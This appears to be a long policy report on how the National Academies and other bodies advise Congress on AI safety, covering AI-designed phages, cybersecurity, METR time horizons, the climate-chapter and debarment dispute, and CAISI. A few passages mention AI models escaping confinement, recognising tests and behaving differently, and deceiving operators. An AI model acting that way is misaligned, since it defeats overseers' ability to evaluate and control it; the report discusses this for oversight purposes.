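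Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, were less reassured. They praised the decision to leave out those viruses but argued that further training could partly undo its effect. In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they wrote that how easy that would be and how well it would work are open questions. They wanted new oversight before the answers were known. They disagree with King mainly about how long the remaining obstacles will last, which a study of phages cannot settle.

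### The recommendation to keep watching

The committee expected its account of AI tools to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should prompt a closer look, rather than predicting when the tools would become dangerous. If scientists assembled a certain kind of dataset, for example, the government would start checking whether AI models had gained a related ability. If one had, officials would assess the risk and consider how to reduce it.

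One of the committee's examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. The phages were new and could copy themselves. The word "predictably" is debatable, since only 16 of nearly 300 worked. But a team with the money to build 300 candidates could reasonably expect some successes, even if it could not tell beforehand which would work. The result was at least close enough to the committee's example to justify an assessment.

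The phage work also exposes a weakness in the strategy. The committee treated new data as the earliest sign of a new ability, partly because AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had depended on a large public collection of known structures. The phage models learned from more than two million phage genomes, without the detailed data on disease that the committee thought a model of a human pathogen would need. Officials who watch only for new datasets may miss abilities developed from existing data, so they would also need to test the models regularly, as the committee recommended.

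The report asked the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to develop the strategy. But the recommendation did not bind either body, and President Trump had revoked the order behind the study in January 2025, two months before the report came out. Even a well-chosen warning sign may have no effect on policy unless the law requires a response, as it did after the polygraph study.

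### The cybersecurity consultation

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is the most recent of the four publications. It came out on June 24, 2026, according to the National Academies. A private gift, the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund, paid for it. The statement of task cites only "growing interest" in the subject and names no agency or congressional committee that requested the work. Bliss, England and Vigna were still gathering views that spring, when they discussed the subject with an Academies forum.

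They concluded that AI would probably favor attackers in the near term. An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can use AI to search for it faster. Defenders have to check each warning, repair systems without breaking them and coordinate with other people, and AI does less to speed up that work. In the longer term, they thought defenders could gain the advantage by using AI to inspect and repair their systems continuously, because defenders can see more of those systems than an attacker can.

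The National Academies also found that AI's abilities in cybersecurity were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that no widely accepted method existed for measuring how well a model could attack or defend a system. In the same month, President Trump ordered a classified process to assess those abilities in frontier models. The officials designing it would have to set their own standard, so Congress has good reason to ask how they chose it.

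Limits on access to advanced models, or on exports of computer chips, might give defenders more time. According to the paper, such limits probably would not work for long, because the technology spreads through many channels, including models that anyone can download. The paper put more weight on better software, faster repairs and incentives for companies to invest in security. It compared the situation with the late 1990s, when businesses connected to the internet much faster than they learned to protect themselves.

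Events have already supported part of this analysis. It warned that AI systems offer no firm guarantees about how they will behave, and about a month later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confinement. However, the statement of task covered AI as a tool for attackers, a tool for defenders and a target, and a model that breaks out on its own does not fit neatly into any of the three. The forecast that defenders will eventually gain the advantage will take years to test. Meanwhile, lawmakers can compare the analysis with the Government Accountability Office's cybersecurity assessment.

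### How much can change during a study

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a rough measure of the pace. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then have AI models try the same tasks. They estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour has a "time horizon" of one hour, however quickly the model itself works.

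METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. More recent estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are nearer four months. Over an 18-month study, the horizon would double about 2.6 times at the slower rate, growing about sixfold, and 4.5 times at the faster rate, growing about 23-fold. If a model could manage one-hour tasks when Congress asked its question, then by the time the answer arrived its successors could manage six-hour tasks at the slower rate, or tasks of nearly three working days at the faster rate.

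| Period | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the life-sciences committee's last public meeting to release | About 5 months | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| The first year after any report's release | 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| From Biden's order to the life-sciences report | 16.5 months | 5-fold | 17-fold |
| An 18-month study | 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |

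The second row shows that a report continues to become outdated after publication. A lawmaker who relies on a year-old report may be missing more change than happened between the committee's last public meeting and the report's release. At the slower rate, the horizon would have grown about a hundredfold between the request for the future-of-work study and its publication.

A horizon six times as long does not make a model six times as dangerous or useful. A 50 percent success rate is too low for much real work, and horizons are shorter when the required rate is 80 percent. METR's tasks also have clear goals and easily scored results, unlike many jobs that involve other people or changing instructions. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

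The measure also does not show whether a model knows how to make a weapon or would deceive its operators, and it does not cover specialized biological tools like those used to write the phage genomes. In another Scientific American article, Berke, an expert, said nobody has a good sense of how fast the ability to design viruses is progressing. The table therefore shows how quickly one general ability could change during a study, but not how quickly biological risk grew while the life-sciences committee was working.

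### Speed and review

The cybersecurity authors worked faster partly because their format left out several steps. Three people wrote the publication, whereas the life-sciences committee had 12 members, held public meetings and made numbered recommendations. The three authors took advice from the Academies' forum and five outside experts, and five other people reviewed the draft.

According to the National Academies, the reviewers did not see the final version or endorse its conclusions, but consensus reports carry much the same notice. The more important difference from a consensus report is that three authors can agree more easily than a balanced committee, so a lawmaker can learn less from their agreement about what other experts think.

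The National Academies explain that the statement of task also ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice. This rule is hard to follow in practice. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), the Academies' news release, opens by saying that the general level of cybersecurity "must rise". Similarly, a senator who opposed chip export controls could quote the authors' doubts about them as the Academies' view, even though no balanced committee had weighed the controls' benefits and drawbacks.

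The life-sciences report's claim about viruses would have become outdated even if the Academies had released the report sooner. If they had released it right after the last public meeting, in October 2024, the claim would have lasted about 11 months instead of six. An update in the fall of 2025 would have helped more. A few committee members could have explained in two pages which sentences the phage work affected. Congress could ask for such updates when it orders a study, and a standing fund like the Needleman gift could pay for them without a new government contract.

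Other parts of the Academies' work need updating less often. The life-sciences committee considered biological threats using a framework the Academies published in 2018, before the current generation of AI models. It covers how usable a technology is, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the damage. These questions remain useful, though an AI model may change the answers. The point about incentives in the cybersecurity work should also last, because companies had reasons to put new products ahead of security long before they had AI.

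Lawmakers can therefore wait for a consensus study on how to judge tests, who should oversee them or what companies have reason to hide. To learn what this year's models can do, they need recent tests and a short explanation of the results, marked with its date. For a decision that depends on both, Congress could order the consensus study first and ask for a rapid consultation shortly before the vote.

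### Loss of control

None of the publications in the Academies' own overview of their work on AI safety is a study of loss of control or of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Kearney (2026) wrote the overview, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, on September 24, when worries about the newest models were in the headlines. It lists work on jobs, biology and cybersecurity, along with a 2024 expert group on the responsible use of AI in research.

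The overview also leaves out the 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical settings, the closest of the four publications to the subject. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* describes that report as covering how to improve the performance and safety of systems such as self-driving cars, medical devices and robots that work near people. The Academies published a feature about the report on October 20, 2025.

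Some of the same problems arise with frontier models. A model that passes 300 trials may still fail later, just as a car that drives well on average may fail in rare conditions. But a frontier model can take on many jobs, including some its developers did not foresee, while a car's job is fairly well defined. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently, which engineers don't usually have to consider with a car. Methods that work for a car may therefore not be enough for a frontier model.

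The Academies' list of AI news and features has one title about human control of AI, a 2022 "Perspectives" piece. Most of the list is about medicine, energy, climate and scientific research. In December 2025 an Academies report recommended that the Energy Department develop large AI models for science. This is a reasonable subject for the Academies, but it means they have given the department more advice on building such models than on keeping them under control.

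Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney that the Academies keep looking for ways to explore how people can pursue and use AI safely, but he did not promise a study on loss of control. Consensus studies usually need a sponsor, and lawmakers have not used the AI bills to request such a study. The cybersecurity consultation shows that the Academies could at least start with a shorter publication paid for by a private gift.

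Even without access to company files, a committee on loss of control could answer questions that don't depend on a particular model, such as what would count as good evidence that a system had deceived its operators, how testers should handle models that can detect when they are being tested, and which incidents companies should have to report. Congress will need those answers whichever body runs the tests.

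## Has the political conflict over the Academies damaged their standing with lawmakers?

The conflict of 2025 and 2026 has turned some influential Republicans in Congress, including the chairman of the House Science Committee, into open critics of the National Academies. They object mainly to the Academies' work on climate change, and the AI reports have played little part in the dispute. But President Trump has ordered an investigation that could cost the Academies most of their federal funding, and a ban on federal contracts would stop their AI studies too.

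### How the conflict grew

In 2025 the Trump administration canceled research grants and contracts across the government, and the Academies lost federal work and laid off staff. Many other institutions also lost money. The University of California's lawyers counted more than $324 million in lost grants between January and June, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The Academies' losses therefore show little about what members of Congress thought of them.

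Congress became involved that September, when James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry and questioned whether a forthcoming Academies study was partisan. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the Academies were using their own money for a fast study of the evidence. The study concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. No agency had asked for the study, so critics could say the Academies had chosen to join a political fight.

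The next dispute was over the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, which the Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The manual is a primary reference for federal judges on scientific questions in lawsuits, according to the National Academies' *Science for Judges*. The fourth edition, published on December 31, 2025, had new chapters on AI and climate science. Nearly two dozen lawsuits were then trying to make oil and gas companies pay for damage from climate change. Republican state attorneys general complained that the climate chapter's authors sided with the plaintiffs.

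The Judicial Center removed the chapter in January 2026. The Academies kept it on their own website, and their opponents began to ask for more than its removal. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) describes most of these events.

| When in 2026 | Who | What they sought |
|---|---|---|
| January | Republican attorneys general | Removal of the climate chapter |
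| March | A second group of Republican attorneys general | An end to federal grants for the Academies and the Judicial Center |
| April | Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee | Details of the professional ties of scientists writing a report on extreme weather |
| May | Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, and ten House colleagues | An investigation into whether to bar the Academies from all federal funding |
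| By July 31 | Babin and two subcommittee chairmen | Documents the Academies had withheld |
| July 19 | President Trump | A suspension and debarment investigation |
| August | 25 Republican attorneys general | Suspension or debarment |

The extreme-weather report came out in July. It was the Academies' first in a decade on attribution science, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular heat wave, storm or flood. Trump then issued his order in a social media post, calling the Academies' climate work "fraudulent, biased, and misleading".

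On August 7 the Academies gave way on the chapter. They took it off their website while an independent review examined how they had produced it. In the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), the Academy acknowledged a duty to examine such questions honestly and act on the answers. Three weeks later, Rosentreter (2026), in *22 state AGs question National Academies’ taxpayer funding*, reported that the attorneys general had called the review an apparent "sham". (The headline gives 22 attorneys general, but the article lists 25 states.)

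Neither review appears to have produced a public result by early December 2026, though a spokesperson had expected the Academies' own review to finish by the fall. The debarment dispute was still going on in late September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and debarment system* (2026).

### What debarment would do

Agencies use suspension and debarment to stop dealing with organizations they consider unreliable. A suspension can last up to 18 months during an investigation, and a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026), an environmental law blog post that defends the Academies, lists the usual grounds, which include willfully failing to perform a contract, owing federal taxes and knowingly hiding evidence of certain crimes. Agencies can also cite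 any other cause serious enough to affect whether the contractor is responsible now. The government has to explain its reasons and let the contractor respond.

The law firm Dorsey & Whitney notes that agencies have traditionally debarred grant recipients only for the worst misconduct, such as fraud. Officials don't have to debar anyone even when they find grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*. Both points favor the Academies. But the decision is up to officials who work for the President, and he has already announced his view of the facts. David Robbins, a contracts lawyer, told Federal News Network that a case gets complicated when the President offers "an apparent conclusion". *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026), which he and a colleague wrote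 earlier, described the order as a threat that bypassed the usual agency process.

About 70 percent of the Academies' funding comes from federal grants and contracts, according to Legal Planet. If they lost all of it, they would have to more than triple their other income to make up the loss. The money would probably run out gradually, because agencies can usually let a debarred contractor finish existing work.

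The harm could also spread beyond the federal government. Many state and local governments use the federal list of excluded contractors, and some banks and nonprofits do so voluntarily, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024). A proposal to debar an organization can put it on the list until officials decide the case. The Academies could therefore lose work before anyone had proved anything against them.

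Congress usually gets a study by having a department commission it, as with the Dietary Guidelines, and debarment would block that route. Congress could still order a study of loss of control in AI systems, but the department it chose could not normally sign the contract unless the law made an exception. The 1863 charter would still require the Academy to answer the government's questions, but the Academy would have much less money to do so.

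Private gifts could pay for some of the work, as a gift did for the Academies' cybersecurity consultation. But critics already cite the Academies' private donors as evidence of bias, and they would have more to object to if gifts replaced federal money.

A court might stop a debarment that punished the Academies for their views. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in the University of California case, leaving in place a ruling that the administration had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints researchers expressed. The ruling is only a partial guide, because those researchers had grants for their own projects, while the Academies mostly sell advice that the government commissions. An agency has more freedom to choose whose advice it buys than to label an adviser irresponsible for reaching an unwelcome conclusion,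 and a judge would have to decide which the agency had done.

### The critics' evidence

The most damaging evidence is a set of emails that Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee released on September 30, 2026. *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, by Roger Pielke Jr., quotes many of them. Pielke is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and had been criticizing the chapter since March.

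In December 2022 the Academies invited Michael Burger, who directs a climate law center at Columbia University, to write the chapter. They suggested he base it on a law review article he had led in 2020. Burger also worked with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. In March 2023 the Judicial Center's research director told him that the committee overseeing the manual did not want him as an author because of his part in the lawsuits. She asked his two coauthors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, to continue. The next day Burger promised them he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and in April Wentz sent Horton a draft with Burger's edits.

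Pielke calls Burger a ghost author. By Pielke's count, more than 40 percent of the text on attributing extreme events came from the 2020 article, word for word or lightly reworded. Wentz had told the Wall Street Journal in March 2026 that Burger wrote none of the chapter, and that the reused material came from sections of the article that she and Horton had written. The emails don't disprove her account of who first wrote those sections, but they show that Burger kept editing the chapter despite being excluded for a conflict of interest, which is a serious failure whoever wrote the sentences.

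The Republican staff chose which emails to publish, and some of those emails show that the Judicial Center, the federal courts' own agency, allowed part of what the attorneys general blame on the Academies. The center's research director knew by November 2023 that the authors had drawn heavily on their earlier work with Burger, although committee staff say Wentz did not tell her that Burger had commented on the draft. The director also approved another member of the same Columbia center as a reviewer.

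Critics make similar complaints about the extreme-weather report. *Die Klima-Begutachtung der National Academies muss wirklich unabhängig sein* (2026), an opinion article published in translation by the German climate-skeptic group EIKE, notes that the report's writers thanked Burger without mentioning his work for Sher Edling. The Bezos Earth Fund, a climate charity, helped pay for the report and has also given $100 million to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The attorneys general objected to the report's many links with people and organizations that had filed briefs in *Suncor v. Boulder*, a climate lawsuit that the Supreme Court heard in October 2026. A shared donor doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding, but the omission about Burger is harder to excuse, because the writers could have disclosed his work in one sentence.

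The attorneys general also objected to the timing. Burnett (2026) reports in *Die Kontroverse um die Klima-Voreingenommenheit der National Academy geht weiter* that the report appeared after the companies' filing deadline but in time for the plaintiffs' lawyers to cite it. That would be unfair to the companies whether or not the Academies planned it. The critics infer the Academies' motive from the timing.

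Burlison and his ten colleagues wanted reviewers with "differing views on climate science". In their letter, they called the Academies a victim of "ideological capture", according to KSMU's *Congressman Eric Burlison asks for investigation into federal funding for NASEM*.

Babin's complaint is about access to records. He and the two subcommittee chairmen acknowledged that the Academies had handed over some material but rejected their broad claims that the rest was privileged or confidential. Until the House committee had everything, the chairmen wrote, policymakers and the public should "carefully evaluate" the findings under inquiry, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation*. Some secrecy is useful because members of an Academies committee may argue less freely if they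 expect Congress to read their early drafts. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the members considered an objection or ignored it.

### The defense

The Academies said they had followed their normal procedures, including peer review, and would release the extreme-weather report when that process was complete. Even when they withdrew the climate chapter, they said the review was about how they had produced it, "not about the validity of climate science".

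Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress wanted the Judicial Center to restore the chapter. They argued that it had passed peer review and drawn on a range of expert sources, and that partisans should not decide which science is accurate. Legal Planet adds that peer review works only if the reviewers know the subject, and that the same Republicans did not object when the government relied on a climate report that had no peer review.

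This is a good answer to the demand for reviewers who reject mainstream climate science. A committee on vaccines doesn't need a member who thinks vaccines never work. But it doesn't address the emails about Burger, because a chapter can describe the science correctly and still come from a bad process. The Academies' supporters often defended the science when critics were attacking the process.

The defenders are more persuasive about the pressure on individual scientists. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) found in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* that Argus Insight, an opposition research firm that former White House aides from Trump's first term helped found, had sent at least nine public records requests to universities where members of the extreme-weather panel worked. Two people left the 15-member panel under this scrutiny. According to TAG24's *Major US science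 body prepares to launch climate change report*, Carly Phillips of the Union of Concerned Scientists said she knew of no other Academies report that had faced as much scrutiny. Her group is not neutral, since the head of its climate litigation work sat on the panel until early 2025. Clark and Harvey (2026) reported in *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment. Here’s what it is* that, after Trump's order, a lawyer at the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund accused the administration of trying to censor scientific consensus.

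The Academies' reversal in August may have reduced trust in them on both sides. They refused to remove the chapter in January, when attorneys general complained about it, but removed it in August, after the President had threatened their funding. The attorneys general pointed out this timing, but a Democrat could take it as a sign that the Academies might also soften a report on AI if the White House disliked it.

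### Does the distrust extend to AI?

The public record of the dispute contains very little about AI. Burlison, Babin and the attorneys general complained about climate work, and the Judicial Center removed the climate chapter but kept the rest of the manual, including the new AI chapter, in use. Democrats defended the climate chapter and had no need to mention AI. The clearest sign of a lawmaker's confidence in the Academies on AI is still H.R. 6402, the grant bill with no cosponsors.

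One critic, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, extended the charge to the whole manual. It told judges that the manual "unfortunately is tainted due to the influence of advocates" and that they should read it with care, if at all. That would cover the AI chapter, but the foundation objects to the Academies' process and identifies no mistake about AI.

This silence is weak evidence that Republicans trust the Academies on AI, because the Academies' AI reports have not yet threatened anyone's money the way attribution science threatens oil companies. A report on the future of work can recommend better data without provoking opposition. The first hard test of trust on AI would come if, for example, a committee concluded that developers could not reliably control their newest models, and families suing a developer then quoted that conclusion in court.

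The developer's allies could then copy the climate campaign by looking for committee members who had advised the plaintiffs and for Academies donors who also funded AI safety groups. Critics of the industry could look for members who had worked for AI companies or owned their shares. Nearly everyone with deep knowledge of frontier models would be open to one of these attacks.

Public records requests would have a lopsided effect, because they apply to scientists at public universities but not to employees of private companies. If university scientists began to refuse invitations to serve on a committee, the Academies would have to rely more on people from industry, and the committee would look less independent.

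Some of the Republicans in the climate dispute also have power over AI bills. Babin's committee would receive the Academies' plan under H.R. 6402. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee received several of the AI testing bills, has introduced legislation to block climate damage lawsuits, according to TAG24. That legislation is not an attack on the Academies, and Cruz could still want their advice on AI. But a sponsor who needs Babin's or Cruz's help with an AI bill now has a reason to leave the Academies out of it.

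It is not known how many lawmakers have changed their minds. Eleven House members, about 5 percent of House Republicans, signed Burlison's letter. Even before the conflict, the parties differed widely in how often they rated the Academies "very trustworthy," so some of the critics may have had little trust to lose. The simplest way to measure any change would be to repeat that survey with a separate question about AI.

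The national laboratories have mostly stayed out of the conflict. *Federal Scientist Shared Draft Climate Lesson For Judges With Lawyer*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, describes how Michael Wehner, then a senior scientist at Lawrence Berkeley, sent an unpublished lesson for judges to a lawyer who was considering a suit against oil companies in March 2023. He had written the lesson for the Environmental Law Institute, a nonprofit, not for the Academies. The institute said it had never communicated with the lawyer. Babin and other Republicans still praise the laboratories' AI work, so Wehner's emails have not had the effect on his laboratory that Burger's had on the Academies.

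### A Democratic House

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and their committee chairmen will decide which inquiries continue. Republicans have used their last months in charge to press their case. A Judiciary subcommittee scheduled a hearing titled *A Climate of Bias* (House Judiciary Committee Republicans, 2026) for November 19, then moved it to December 1. That day, Fisher's *House GOP* (2026) described Republicans' charge that activists and plaintiffs' lawyers were using seminars and guides to influence judges.

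Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, describes what the committee will take up in January, including climate science and the Environmental Protection Agency, in Curwood and Doering (2026), *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*. She could drop Babin's demand for documents and could ask the administration for its records on the debarment investigation. Committee Democrats recently pursued a similar question about National Science Foundation grants. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* reports that the foundation's records indicate the White House sent a list of grants to cut. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, accused Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, of trying to mislead Congress about this. The White House denied that the records contradicted Kratsios.

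The Academies may have to compete for the new majority's attention. *Climate Lawfare's Next Chapter* (Heins, 2026), a post on a free-market energy blog, lists four priorities of Robert Garcia, the California Democrat expected to lead the Oversight Committee. They are the Trump family's business dealings, immigration enforcement, corporate profiteering and the Jeffrey Epstein files.

The House also cannot stop a debarment by itself, because executive branch officials make that decision. It could put protection for the Academies into a spending bill, but the Senate would have to agree and Trump would have to sign it. A Democratic chair acting alone can invite the Academies' experts to testify on AI and give their reports more attention. This would increase consultation, the first part of the test for a trusted authority, but it would not make Republicans any more likely to accept the advice.

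A year of friendly hearings under Democratic chairs might make the Academies harder for Republicans to defend, because Trump's supporters could cite the hearings as evidence for his claim that the Academies are "run by Radical Left Dumocrats". The AI bills with the best claim to broad support have sponsors from both parties, such as Hawley and Blumenthal or Maloy and Jacobs. Each sponsor has to defend the bill's source of advice to colleagues, so an adviser that only one of them can defend is of limited use to both.

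The independent review of the climate chapter is the Academies' one chance to change this that doesn't depend on who runs the House. The attorneys general listed what they would accept as independent: an outside panel; reviewers who are not activists, litigants or Academies employees; a stated scope that covers the main criticisms; and published findings. None of these conditions requires anyone to doubt climate science. The Academies announced the review in August but did not say who would conduct it.

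## Which other bodies do lawmakers rely on for AI safety advice?

Lawmakers have many other sources of advice on AI safety, but none combines access to the newest models with independence and openness. Congress's researchers and auditors are independent, but they work mostly from published evidence. Executive branch evaluators can test unreleased models, but they answer to the President and now publish little. Scientists at AI companies know the models best, but a bad result would hurt their employers.

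The table compares these sources with the laboratories and the Academies. RAND is a nonprofit research organization with large defense contracts, and the International AI Safety Report is a yearly review by experts from many countries.

| Source | Access to models | Speed | Independence from industry | Independence from the President | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Public models | Days to weeks | High | High | Reports public, memos to members private |
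| GAO | Public models | Months to years | High | High | High |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Can test before release | Depends on companies for access | Low | Low since June 2026 |
| NSA and partner agencies | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Up to 30 days before wider release | Depends on companies for access | Low | Very low |
| Company scientists | Complete | Immediate | None | Limited | Companies decide |
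| METR and other private evaluators | What companies allow | Weeks | Partial | High | Partial |
| RAND | Mostly public models | Weeks to months | Fairly high | Partial, because of federal contracts | High, except for classified work |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some unreleased models | Weeks | Depends on companies for access | High | Partial |
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Yearly, with updates | Fairly high | High | High |
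| State expert panels | None of their own | Months | Fairly high | High | High |
| National laboratories | Some unreleased models | Weeks to months | Partial | Low | Low on nuclear work |
| National Academies | None of their own | Months to years | Fairly high | High in law, but funding is under threat | High for final reports |

### Congress's own advisers

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which existed from 1972 to 1995, was designed to advise Congress on technical disputes. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board and approved its studies. Committee chairs requested most of them. OTA's staff wrote the reports with advice from a panel of experts and interested groups. Unlike an Academies committee, the panel didn't have to agree on the text. Each report set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending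 one.

Congress once had technical staff who served both parties and could return to explain their work when a bill came to a vote, a service that neither the laboratories nor the Academies offer.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. Critics said that OTA's studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it published doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The office's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not protect it. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an unsuccessful effort to save it. Congress ended the office's funding but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it could reopen the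 office with a single appropriation.

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, is much faster. Its analysts answer members' questions in confidence and publish short briefs. Within five weeks of President Trump signing Executive Order 14409, on testing AI models for cyber risks, it had published an explanation of the order. The analysts pointed out that the order did not define the models it covered and provided no new money. They also warned that companies could leave gaps in the testing by declining to take part.

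A committee aide could turn each of those points into a question for a hearing. But the analysts don't test models, so they would need evidence from a laboratory or another evaluator to say whether 30 days was long enough to find a dangerous ability.

GAO does more in-depth studies. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of cyberattacks. In one case in February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit weak and stolen passwords. In another case in June, someone built a test laboratory in which AI agents tried malicious code against different security products.

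The GAO staff also found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well generative AI can attack or defend a system. The Academies' cybersecurity authors had reached almost the same conclusion in June. Their agreement is useful to a lawmaker who distrusts either body, but it is weaker evidence than two separate tests would be, because both bodies assessed published work and expert opinion from the same field.

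GAO gave policymakers 16 options, including building more AI testing environments, requiring a person to approve important actions that an AI security tool starts, and keeping a simpler backup system in case the tool fails. GAO did not rank the options, which helps it stay acceptable to both parties but leaves the difficult choice to members of Congress.

GAO can also investigate the government's evaluators, because the law gives it access to agency records. In August 2026, several House Democrats asked it to examine staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the agencies that carry out the June order. CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). A similar investigation could show Congress whether the agencies have enough qualified people to test frontier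 models.

The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, which gives GAO more protection from the President than a laboratory director has. GAO still uses outside expertise, such as the National Academy of Medicine material in its 2020 assessment of AI in patient care. GAO's test of four chatbots used products available to it without special access, so it could not replace a laboratory's test of an unreleased model.

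### CAISI's access and its silence

CAISI has more access to unreleased models than GAO does. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

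OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American frontier developers as participants. A committee comparing their models could therefore learn more from CAISI than from any one company.

A month later, the White House told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress started asking why the public reports had stopped.

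The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days in April, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By October the administration had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

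In November, two former officials said staff at the US center for AI safety were reporting informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics feared political appointees might change or suppress findings, while others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money. The center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

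Both views could prove right. Better access to the President might help CAISI get a company to fix a model, but make Democrats in Congress less likely to believe its findings. The center also has no law of its own to protect its work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would give it one.

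Unlike the laboratories, CAISI offers lawmakers a record of comparing many companies' models across several kinds of risk. It still relies on the laboratories for nuclear questions, which it can bring to them through the TRAINS taskforce.

### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

The June order assigned the main work on cyber risks to the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA. They develop the classified tests and design the framework for companies to volunteer their models. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, according to the order in the Federal Register.

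BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May and finds that only the signed version lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the company shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought a single trial with human participants could take months, so a few difficult tests could easily take up all 30 days.

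The order forbids officials to treat the reviews as a compulsory license, so a company can decline a review and still release its model. If officials and companies know which models the government has reviewed but Congress doesn't, lawmakers can't tell whether a lack of bad news means the models passed or nobody tested them.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not say who had seen the unpublished framework or when companies would start using it. In *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor columnist argued that this mattered less than critics feared, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe and the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of new cyber abilities, which it has reason to keep private. That may justify hiding test questions and weaknesses, but it is a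 poor reason to hide the rules from the members of Congress who oversee the agencies.

Intelligence agencies can issue public warnings. On June 22, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious cyberattacks were only months from being widely available. A former intelligence official wrote in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that he could not recall another joint public warning from the five countries. Such a warning can get lawmakers' attention quickly, but it doesn't let them examine the evidence behind it.

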